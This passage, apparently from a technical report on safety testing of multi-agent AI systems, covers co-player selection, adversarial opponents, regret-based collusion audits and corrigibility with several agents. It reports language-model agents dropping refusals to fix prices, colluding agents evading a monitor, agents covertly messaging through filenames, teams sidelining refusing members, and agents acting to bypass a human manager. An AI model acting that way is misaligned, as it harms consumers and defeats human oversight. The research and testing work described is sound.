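The agents in the Arena adapt differently from the Q-learning sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues. The Arena agents' weights stay fixed, and they learn about their rivals from the emails and notes of the current game. This can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Miranda reports that Opus 5 at first refused to collude for ethical reasons and later gave in. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization".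 A test that ended early would have recorded both models as refusing to collude.

It is less clear why the refusals weakened. The rivals' emails or price cuts may have caused it, but a model's earlier commitments might also fade over thousands of messages, whoever it deals with. A solo run can't separate the two explanations, because the model has nobody to collude with.

A single game also leaves out the slower changes that owners and developers make, which can be large. Between Andon Labs' posts of late May and late September 2026, the newest Claude Opus model went from fixing prices occasionally, to fixing them in every game in July, to not fixing them at all. Anyone who used the July games to predict the September model's behavior would have wrongly expected it to fix prices.

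## Which other agents should a test include?

Results in Vending-Bench Arena depended heavily on which models shared the market, so a tester who adds other agents also has to decide which ones to include. The table lists five designs, roughly from weakest to strongest, though a weaker design sometimes catches a failure that a stronger one misses.

| Co-players in the test | What the tester needs | What a low failure rate supports |
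|---|---|---|
| Copies of the system | Only the system itself | It rarely fails where everyone uses the same version |
| A fixed panel of other models | Access to those models | It rarely fails with those models, in the proportions tested |
| Held-out co-players | Agents that the developer has not trained or tuned against | It rarely fails with unfamiliar agents of a similar kind |
| Co-players that learn during the test | A learning method, a goal and enough time | It rarely fails once such a learner has adapted for that long |
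| Opponents trained to cause the failure | A way to score the failure, and computing power | Attackers with that method and budget rarely succeed |

### Copies of the system

The easiest design to set up fills every place in a shared task with copies of the system under test. The tester runs the task many times and counts failures by the group as well as by each agent. This design suits a product that might become very common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The paper's test suite, Melting Pot, therefore includes some scenarios in which a single policy controls every player.

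In one Melting Pot game, players carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running. One group of agents did well together and with unfamiliar partners, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Only the test with copies revealed that some of the agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

The design misses failures that appear only with unfamiliar partners, like those in the laser tag game.

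### A fixed panel of other models

A tester can instead run the system with each agent in a fixed panel and average the results. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a panel of 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Language models matched or beat the best of these strategies. Anyone can repeat such a test on later models because the panel stays the same.

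The average depends on who is on the panel, however. The table gives invented failure rates for two systems in a market.

| Co-player | System X fails | System Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price steady | 2% | 6% |
| Undercuts | 4% | 8% |
| *Average of these two* | *3%* | *7%* |
| Proposes a cartel | 30% | 10% |
| *Average of all three* | *12%* | *8%* |

X looks safer with the first two co-players, but adding the third reverses the ranking. Which system is safer in use depends on how common cartel proposers are. If they make up a share w of deployed co-players and the other two types are equally common, X fails in 3 + 27w per cent of cases and Y in 7 + 3w per cent, so X is safer only if w is below one sixth.

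Near-duplicates can also change the result. If the panel has five slightly different undercutters instead of one, X averages 7.4% and Y 8%, so X is ahead again. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* with three agents. A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. All three have the same average, but adding a second copy of C makes B look better than A.

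Such circles occur in practice. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, one version of the Go program AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings, the standard skill ratings in chess, predicted the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that evaluators still use Elo widely, including to rank language models.

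Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which takes the weights from the equilibrium of a game where one player picks systems and the other picks the co-players that are hardest for them. Duplicates share a single weight, so adding more of them doesn't change the result. In the example above, both systems fail most often with the cartel proposer, so it gets all the weight and the comparison becomes 30% against 10%.

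*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises the method because it may judge an agent on only a few tasks and gives evaluators no way to weight tasks by importance. These problems matter less when testing for a failure that must never happen, since the tester wants to know the worst case anyway. For an average failure rate, it makes more sense to weight each co-player by how common it is in deployment. Either way, it helps to report the result for each co-player separately so that others can apply their own weights.

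### Held-out co-players

A developer who keeps adjusting a system until it does well with a panel of agents may only be fitting it to that panel. Held-out co-players prevent this because the developer can't access them until the test.

Each Melting Pot scenario has two parts. The substrate is the game's physical world, including its map and rules, and the background population is a set of agents that the researchers trained in advance and used only for testing. Developers can train their own agents in the substrate as much as they like, but not with the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a later version, explains that the tested agents already know the substrate so that the test can isolate how they cope with unfamiliar individuals.

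The original suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority and the agents under test have to adapt to their conventions. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority and have to deal with a few unfamiliar agents. The researchers trained many of the background agents to behave in a particular way, such as cleaning a polluted river only when others were cleaning it too.

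Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version in which the players shared their rewards during training. In two coordination games, two of the prosocial versions scored about as well as the selfish ones with their training partners, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative players they hadn't trained with could exploit them.

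That ranking could mislead a safety tester, because the main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background agents' rewards and found that they were higher on average alongside prosocial agents. A developer who chose agents by the main score might therefore choose those that leave others worse off.

The Concordia contest applied the same design to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents in 2024. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and the teams wrote the surrounding code, such as code to manage memory. The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages. Teams could practise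 on public scenarios, but the organisers held back the final scenarios and their co-players.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Requirements for persuasion, negotiation and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final scenarios. Unfamiliar co-players may be part of the reason, but the final scenarios also differed in other ways, and some included co-players that weren't inclined to cooperate. The contest doesn't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than current models, so the scores are out of date, though the design may still be useful. A high cooperation score also doesn't prove that an agent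 is safe, since agents can cooperate to fix prices.

The background agents in Melting Pot don't learn during the test. Testing with held-out co-players like these can reveal part of the population gap but not the reaction gap.

### How many co-players are enough?

Suppose a system completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^300. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

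1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose those runs used only ten types of co-player, drawn at random from all the types in deployment, with 30 runs each. The runs are no longer independent draws from deployment, because 30 runs with the same co-player say little about the others. If a share q of all types would trigger a failure, the chance of drawing ten that don't is (1 − q)^10. The 95% upper bound on q is

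1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

About a quarter of the co-player types in deployment could therefore trigger the failure, even though the tester has seen 300 clean runs.

The tester could spread the same 300 runs over more types, but would then learn less about each.

| Types tested | Runs with each | Upper bound on the share of types that would trigger a failure in that many runs | Chance of catching a type that triggers a failure in 10% of runs, if the tester draws it |
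|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 30 | 10 | 9.5% | 65% |
| 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 27% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0% | 10% |

The last row is best for estimating the average failure rate across all co-players. If that rate is μ, a test with k types has at most a (1 − μ)^k chance of recording no failures. The chance reaches this limit when each type triggers the failure either always or never, because repeated runs with the same type then add no information. Repeated runs are more useful for finding out whether a particular co-player is dangerous.

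These bounds hold only if the test agents are drawn at random from the co-players in deployment. Melting Pot and Concordia use hand-picked background agents, so no number of runs without a failure with those agents would give a bound for a real market. Ten models may also amount to fewer than ten types if several have the same developer or similar training data.

Smaller markets are easier to test. If only 20 types exist and the tester draws ten of them without a failure, the same reasoning limits the dangerous types to at most three of the 20, or 15%. If the tester can include all 20, sampling isn't a problem until one of them changes.

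### Co-players that learn during the test

When a test includes a co-player that learns, the tester gives it an ordinary goal, such as profit, and lets it train against the release version of the system until the co-player's behaviour settles. The tester records failures throughout, because harm may appear early and then fade, or appear only later. If the system will also learn in deployment, it should learn during the test too.

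*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B to maximise its own reward in a negotiation game against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 17 times its size. The small model's reward rose during training while the large model's fell, partly because the large model accepted misleading proposals. GPT-5 nano was similarly vulnerable. A test that froze both models at the start would have understated the risk.

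The small model could not exploit agents that the researchers had trained with Advantage Alignment. Those agents reciprocate much as tit-for-tat does, so the small model's best response was to cooperate, and it learned to do so. Cooperation is a good result in this game, but the same kind of reciprocity makes the copying seller's customers pay more.

A simpler option is to switch the co-player's strategy partway through the test. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* did this in one experiment, and the models recognised the switch. But a scripted switch happens whatever the system does, so it can't show how an adaptive agent would react to the system.

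Tests that include learning agents often end too soon. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to collude with new partners, but this took far longer than a typical safety test lasts. Security tests have a similar gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions, such as a false memory that affects an agent's behaviour weeks later.

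Learning also reduces the number of independent trials. A thousand simulated weeks with one learner count as a single trial, because what it learns early affects everything that follows. To get 300 trials, the tester has to train the co-player from scratch 300 times.

### Opponents trained to cause the failure

The strongest design replaces the other agent's ordinary goal with that of making the tested system fail. For example, the tester might give the other agent 1 point whenever the system leaks a password, then train that agent to score as many points as possible.

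In a two-player zero-sum game, pursuing profit and attacking the system are the same thing. Exploitability then measures the worst case. If v is the system's payoff at equilibrium and u(π, σ) is its payoff when it uses policy π against opponent σ, then

exploitability(π) = v − (the lowest u(π, σ) over all opponents σ).

A trained opponent may not be the most damaging one, so the loss it causes is a lower bound on the tested system's exploitability. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. An opponent that always plays paper gains an average of 0.25 points per round. If training finds only an opponent that always plays rock, that opponent gains nothing on average, and the tester wrongly concludes that the player has no weakness.

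Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much a trained opponent can miss by testing it on simple poker players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Their opponent found 99% of the possible gain against a player that moved at random, but only 69% against one that always called (matched every bet). An older method designed specifically for poker found 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. A tester who used only one method would have underestimated how exploitable one of the players was by about a third. It is therefore better to try several kinds of attacker and report the system's worst result.

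A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program they had trained, their opponent learned to beat an early version but not later ones. They suspect that the opponent won no games at first, so it had nothing to learn from. Yet the ordinary chess engine Stockfish could beat the program at strong settings.

If the system makes only one simple choice at a time, testers can sometimes calculate an upper bound on what any opponent could gain against it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines six models in a version of matching pennies, where one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. Opponents fitted to the models' replies gained between 16% and 56% over their equilibrium payoff. When Claude Haiku 5.5 had access to a randomizer, the fitted opponent gained nothing, but the confidence bounds still allow a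 gain of up to 14.3% for an ideal opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities. A long conversation has far too many possible moves for such a calculation.

Because the worst case is usually unknown, Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses a related measure for a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Trained opponents gained about 1 point per round against an early version and less against later versions. The later versions were evidently harder to exploit with that method, though a better method might have gained more points.

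Many security tests instead use a fixed set of attacks, which takes fewer resources and is easier to repeat. These tests generally understate the risk from adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker can try every attack in the set and then modify those that fail, so with enough time it does at least as well as the fixed set and can do much better, as adaptive attackers did against the repaired versions of KataGo.

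Trained opponents can also make a system look worse than it is. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won at Go by exploiting the way the software counts points at the end of a game. Human players would have removed that opponent's dead stones and given the win to the other side. An attacker trained only to cause harm may also use methods that an ordinary business would avoid because they cost it money.

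### Which policies would other owners choose?

Most owners of other agents don't want to attack the system, but they won't keep a policy that loses money. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates which policies they would settle on. The analyst chooses a short list of policies, simulates every combination many times, and solves the resulting table of average payoffs for an equilibrium (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*). A safety tester could also record harm in these simulations to estimate how much occurs at the equilibrium.

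In their example, three bidders in a series of auctions can bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what each item is worth to them. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium was for all three to bid 30%. That is the lowest option, so the equilibrium might well change if the analyst added a 20% bid.

Lanctot and colleagues automated the search for missing policies with an algorithm called policy-space response oracles:

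1. Simulate every combination of the starting policies and put the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table to get a mix of policies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each player, hold the other players' mix fixed and train a new policy that does as well as possible against it.
4. Add the new policies to the table and simulate the missing combinations.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the new policies bring no improvement or the budget runs out.

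For example, suppose the two-seller market lasts exactly 100 weeks and the two starting policies are charging 9 every week and copying the rival. The table gives the row seller's average weekly profit and includes a third policy that the algorithm may add.

| | Rival always charges 9 | Rival copies | Rival copies, then charges 9 in week 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 9 | 150 | 151.5 | 151.5 |
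| Copy | 148.5 | 200 | 198 |
| Copy, then charge 9 in week 100 | 148.5 | 201 | 199.5 |

The two starting policies allow one equilibrium in which both sellers always charge 9 and another in which both copy each other and stay at 10. If the algorithm picks the first, no new policy does better, so it stops without finding any overcharging. If it picks the second, the best response is to copy for 99 weeks and undercut in the last, which raises the average from 200 to 201. Once both sellers do this, undercutting in week 99 becomes profitable, and each further round can bring the cut forward by another week. The sellers still charge 10 for 90 weeks after ten rounds, but they always charge 9 after about a hundred.

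The tester's answer therefore depends on which equilibrium the algorithm picks and when it stops. It also depends on the known end date, because without a last week the undercutting would not start. Lanctot and colleagues warn that outside two-player zero-sum games, new policies can fit one equilibrium too closely. They partly address this by giving every policy in the mix at least a small probability.

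The table also grows quickly. Three interchangeable bidders choosing among three policies have ten distinct combinations, but ten bidders choosing among ten policies have 92,378. Researchers are working on variants that need less computation or produce more readable policies. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the game simulations, while in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) language models write the policies as code.

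### Realism and cost

Testers can use *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, to groups of agents. The agents browse the web, write code, operate a desktop, serve customers or divide up shared resources. An ORBIT experiment has six parts that the tester can set separately, including the agents and their connections, the task, the attack and the defence. The tester can therefore change the co-players and keep everything else the same.

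The arrangement of the agents can matter a great deal. Harmful browsing requests succeeded in 17% of cases when Qwen3-235B worked alone and in 36% when it worked in a team with a central agent that coordinated the others. The choice of model mattered even more, since the rate for models working alone ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for Llama 70B.

The type of bad co-player also mattered. In shared coding tasks, a single compromised agent succeeded in 72% of runs without a defence and in 12% when a language-model monitor checked every action. A pair of colluding agents succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor, probably because each agent's actions looked harmless separately. The 95% interval for the colluding pair runs from 19% to 44%, so the monitor might have a modest effect. But a developer who tested the monitor only against a single compromised agent would have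 been far too confident in it.

ORBIT's tasks are fairly realistic, with real code repositories and working browsers, but its attacks follow fixed templates. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. For example, no malware request succeeded when the agents had security instructions, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate was 2.3%. That limit applies only to similar requests, and an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal could succeed more often.

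Hagag and colleagues tested about 90 conditions, a small fraction of those the software allows. Even five models, four arrangements, four attacks and five defence settings make 400 combinations, before the tester chooses a task or repeats a run. Training an opponent also takes much more computation than running a fixed one. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised AI chips for a day to train opponents for large games such as chess and Go.

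Some guarantees hold whichever other agents are present, so testing them doesn't require a choice of co-players. For everything else, the choice should depend on the claim being tested. A firm that wants to know its system's average failure rate could sample co-players from records of the agents the system has met, and run each one once. For a failure that must never happen, a few well-funded attackers are probably more useful than hundreds of ordinary co-players. Past records are a poor guide to which agents a system will meet after an update, since a system that becomes easier to exploit will attract agents that had no reason to deal with the old version.

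## Which safety guarantees hold whoever else is present?

A safety guarantee holds whoever else is present if it keeps expected harm V(π; σ) at or below b for every co-player policy σ, where π is the system's policy and b is the maximum acceptable harm. Equilibrium policies limit a player's own losses in this way in two-player zero-sum games, but few markets or workplaces are zero-sum. Other guarantees restrict what the system can do, or set a standard it can meet whatever its co-players do.

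### Limits on one agent's actions

The simplest guarantee comes from a check that the agent's actions must pass before they take effect. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any order above 1,000 shares, any price above 9.50 or any attempt to open a file outside one folder. The limit holds however a co-player influences the agent. The check may have bugs, but a tester can look for them without simulating any co-players. In the two-seller market, a cap of 9.50 stops the copying seller from charging 10, whoever its rival is. A cap of 10.50 would still allow that price, so whoever sets the cap needs a rough idea of the competitive price.

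A limit bounds only the quantity it applies to. An agent limited to 1,000 shares per order can still buy 500,000 shares in a day by sending 500 orders. Similarly, if each of n agents can take at most a share L of a market, together they can take up to nL. Fifty agents limited to 2% each can therefore take the whole market without any of them breaking its limit, and copies of one model may well all buy at the same moment. Keeping their total to 10% would require a limit of 0.2% each, and that limit would have to fall whenever another agent joined.

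Price caps don't have this problem, because if every price is at most 9.50, so is their average. For totals, someone has to run a shared quota. An exchange could keep one counter for all 50 agents and reject any order that would take their combined total past 10%. Circuit breakers also work at the level of the whole market.

Software can check the size of an order much more easily than it can determine what a program will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that when agents write and run programs, no filter can always tell whether a program behaves like a known dangerous one. The question is answerable in principle for real computers because they are finite, but answering it can take an enormous amount of work. If an agent's choices depend on the last L items it has read, each with one of m possible values, a tester who can only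 observe those choices may need m^L + L − 1 observations to be certain that the agent is safe. For ten items with ten possible values each, that is just over 10 billion observations.

These are worst-case results for filters that never make a mistake. A filter that blocks too much can avoid them, since an agent that isn't allowed to run programs can't run a dangerous one.

### Guarantees that depend on a condition

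Engineers often can't prove that software is safe in every environment, so they prove that it is safe if its environment meets a stated condition. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) links this method, called assume–guarantee reasoning, to a 1983 work by Jones. The engineer completes the proof once, and the operator then monitors whether the condition holds during use.

After its first week, the copying seller charges 10 only if its rival did so the week before. So if any rival, including one that learns, charges 10 in at most k weeks, the copying seller does so in at most k + 1. The operator can count the rival's high prices and withdraw the software as soon as the rival charges 10 for the sixth time. By then, the copying seller will have overcharged in at most six weeks.

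The proof doesn't establish how likely the rival is to meet the condition. Here the software itself makes a breach likely, since the best long-run response to a copying seller is to stay at 10. A condition is more useful if co-players have no reason to break it, or if someone can enforce it. It also has to concern something the operator can observe, such as prices, rather than the rival's intentions.

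Engineers need to be more careful when they verify several agents that each rely on the others. For example, two sellers might each copy the price the other charged the week before. Each will charge 9 if the other did, but that doesn't guarantee that either will charge 9, because if both open at 10, both stay at 10. If both open at 9, each charges 9 in week 2 because the other did in week 1, and the same reasoning covers every later week.

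### Regret as a standard for competition

A regulator could instead check whether a seller responded competitively to whatever its rivals did. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose such an audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, using records from the real market. They doubt that tests on simulated inputs can establish whether a seller behaves competitively, partly because the seller could hide the inputs that lead to collusion, much as Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests.

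A competing seller charges roughly the best price for itself given what the others charge. A colluding seller keeps its price high even though a cut would pay immediately. The audit measures this with calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned per period by consistently replacing each price it used with the best alternative:

R = max over s of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(s(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)], where uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p).

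T is the number of periods, pₜ the price in period t, and c the seller's cost per unit. The replacement rule s might be "charge 9 whenever you charged 10". The quantity xₜ(p) is what the seller would have sold at price p in period t if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

Policy regret would also account for how rivals react. Hartline and colleagues deliberately leave out these reactions because a seller that considers them may learn to keep its price high.

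Against a rival that always charges 9, the copying seller could have earned 150 more in the first week and nothing more after that, so its regret over 100 weeks is 1.5 per week. Against a rival that stays at 10, it could have earned 300 every week instead of 200, so its regret is 100 per week. The same program therefore passes the audit with the first rival but fails with the second. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) points out that the audit measures what happened in one particular run, not the algorithm itself.

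A developer can still get a guarantee before release. Blum and Mansour, and separately Stoltz, designed learning algorithms whose expected calibrated regret approaches zero whatever prices the rivals set. A seller that uses one can eventually meet the standard without predicting what its rivals will do.

### A worked audit

For every period, the seller must record its price, its sales and the probability with which its software would have chosen each possible price. The auditor doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices. To estimate sales at every price, the auditor uses

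estimated xₜ(p) = xₜ(p) / qₜ(p) if the seller charged p, and 0 if it didn't,

where qₜ(p) is the recorded probability of charging p. A price that the seller charges a tenth of the time counts ten times as much when it appears, so the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 6 charges 10 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, while its rival always charges 10. Over 1,000 weeks, the seller charges 9 in about 100 weeks, selling 100 units in each, and 10 in about 900 weeks, selling 50 units in each. Estimated weekly sales are (100 × 100 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 100 units at 9 and (900 × 50 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 50 units at 10. The seller's estimated weekly profit is therefore 300 at 9 and 200 at 10. Replacing 10 with 9 would gain 100 in 90% of weeks, so the regret is 90 per week.

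Now suppose the rival always charges 9, and the seller charges 9 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. In weeks when the seller charges 10, it earns 150 less than it would have at 9, so its regret averages 15 a week, all of it from experimenting with the higher price.

The regulator chooses a target r, adds an error margin to the estimated regret and passes the seller if the sum is at most 2r. With a target of 20 per week the cut-off is 40, which separates the two sellers. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so a seller with too few records fails. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of periods is enough:

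T = 2 ln(2k² / α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1 / q_min + 1)².

k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest price, q_min is the smallest probability the seller ever gives to any price, and α is the acceptable chance of error. Sales are shares of the whole market. With that much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every cost the regulator considers possible fails with probability at least 1 − α.

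In the example, k = 2, p_max = 10, q_min = 0.1 and α = 5%. Dividing the target of 20 per week by the 100 buyers gives 0.2. T is then about 12.3 million weeks, or more than 200,000 years. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need a quarter of that time before its error margin fell below the cut-off. A market with one price per second would produce 12.3 million records in about 142 days, and the 2025 paper describes the audit as better suited to fast online markets.

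More experiments would speed up the audit but cost money. Raising q_min to 0.2 cuts the required data by 70% but doubles the competing seller's regret to 30, above the target.

### Prices the seller never charges

The 2024 audit requires a seller to try every possible price occasionally, including prices that make no business sense. The 2025 version removes this requirement by measuring pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the records. The auditor assumes only that sales never rise when the price does, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than sales at the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor uses the whole market as the upper limit.

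For example, suppose a seller always charges 9 beside a rival that also charges 9, and sells 50 units a week for a profit of 150. It never has to try 6.50, because even selling to all 100 buyers at that price would have earned only 50. But it has never charged 10, so the auditor has to allow for the possibility that it would still have sold 50 units at that price and earned 200. The seller's pessimistic regret is therefore 50 per week and it fails the audit, although it would in fact have sold nothing at 10. To pass, it has to charge 10 occasionally and record the lost sales.

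Hartline and colleagues intend this because they think the seller should have to show that it is competing. They also prove that a more lenient audit could not reliably catch high regret. If a firm doesn't store its software's probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from recent prices, as long as the software changes its behaviour slowly.

### How a seller can pass with high prices

A regulator usually knows only a range for the seller's cost, so the auditor uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest estimated regret. For the colluding seller in the worked example, the estimated regret at an assumed cost c between 6 and 8 is 0.9 × (400 − 50c).

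| Assumed cost | Regret per week | Result with a cut-off of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (true cost) | 90 | Fail |
| 7 | 45 | Fail |
| 8 | 0 | Pass |

The seller can therefore pass by acting as if its cost were 8, unless the regulator can rule that out.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and gave each program its true cost. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. A regulator using a cut-off of 0.006 would pass this seller if it considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in each market, and suggest that suppliers of pricing software could have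 to log the costs their customers enter.

A regulator might also choose too weak a measure of regret. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, and many common learning algorithms keep it low. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has calibrated regret.

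The 2025 paper shows that the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even when no seller has private information. Many algorithms with low regret by this measure nearly always charge the price that would have earned the most so far. An opponent can exploit this by setting its own prices so that a high price would have earned the algorithm the most. In the market that Hartline and colleagues construct, both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price a substantial share of the time and earn more than they would in equilibrium, yet both end up with best-in-hindsight regret close to zero.

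### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment after a price cut as evidence of collusion. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that prices can be far above the competitive level without such punishment. In their model, the first seller commits to a learning algorithm with low regret. The second seller then picks any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random prices would. It can draw its prices from a fixed distribution and ignore the first seller, in which case it can't punish a price cut.

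In a simplified example, supply costs nothing, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes every sale. The second seller draws its price at random each round, and the chance that the price is at least x is 0.37/x for any x from 0.37 to 1. It therefore charges the maximum price of 1 in 37% of rounds. If the first seller charges just under x, it makes the sale with probability 0.37/x and earns about 0.37 per round, whatever x is. A tiny adjustment to the second seller's distribution makes a price just under 1 the first seller's best choice, so the first seller learns to charge that.

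The first seller then makes the sale whenever the second charges 1. In the other 63% of rounds the second seller is cheaper and makes the sale, earning an average of 0.37 per round over all rounds. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, although competition would have pushed the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only that the price reaches at least a small fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results also suggest at least 2/e, or about 74%.

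The first seller has almost no regret of either kind, so it would pass the audit. The second would fail because, with the first seller's price just under 1, it could have undercut slightly in every round and earned almost 1 instead of 0.37. The second seller has no incentive to do this, because the first would learn to undercut it in turn.

An audit of one seller therefore can't guarantee low prices, but an audit of every seller sometimes can. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no seller gains by consistently replacing one of its own prices with another. In the two-seller markets that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider, prices at such an equilibrium are competitive.

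### Permissions and refusals that don't add up

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. Low calibrated regret composes, but many safety properties don't. Suppose one office agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the firm. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera proves that two harmless capabilities that jointly unlock a forbidden one are enough to break composition. In recorded runs of AI agents that used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one capability at once, though most of these combinations were presumably harmless.

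Checking the whole group's permissions together restores the guarantee. The operator lists every capability that any member has, adds whatever those capabilities unlock, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the final list contains nothing forbidden, the group can't do anything forbidden, whatever its members intend. But the operator has to know every member and every way capabilities combine, which is difficult when some agents belong to other companies.

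Keeping the agents apart would also work if they couldn't communicate. But Anderson describes how OpenAI agents secretly exchanged messages through filenames in a compromised software store during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Refusals can also fail as a safeguard when agents work in a group. If each of ten agents independently refuses a harmful task 90% of the time, and one willing agent is enough, the group goes ahead 65% of the time. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, observed a similar failure in simulated consulting firms. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them.

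With Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, a single agent scored 2.92 points higher than a team on a seven-point scale of adherence to Anthropic's ethical guidelines. The gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, so the teams' lower refusal rate explains only part of it. Teams also divided the work into narrow sub-problems, which led agents to lose sight of the ethical constraints on the whole task. Adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

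### Agents that defer to people only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason an agent might do so willingly. An agent that knows it may have misjudged an action can do better by letting a better-informed person decide. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether this reasoning still holds with several agents. They call an agent corrigible if it values waiting for approval at least as highly as acting at once or switching itself off.

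In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or stop either one. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each would earn alone. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

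| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, because its expected profit is 0.49 if it waits and 0.48 if it acts. Agent 2 also prefers to wait if agent 1 is off, so each agent would pass a test on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. The only equilibrium in which neither randomises is for both to act, bypassing the manager. Each wants to prevent the manager from running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

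For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact condition. An agent on its own waits if

|mean| ≤ variance / (2β),

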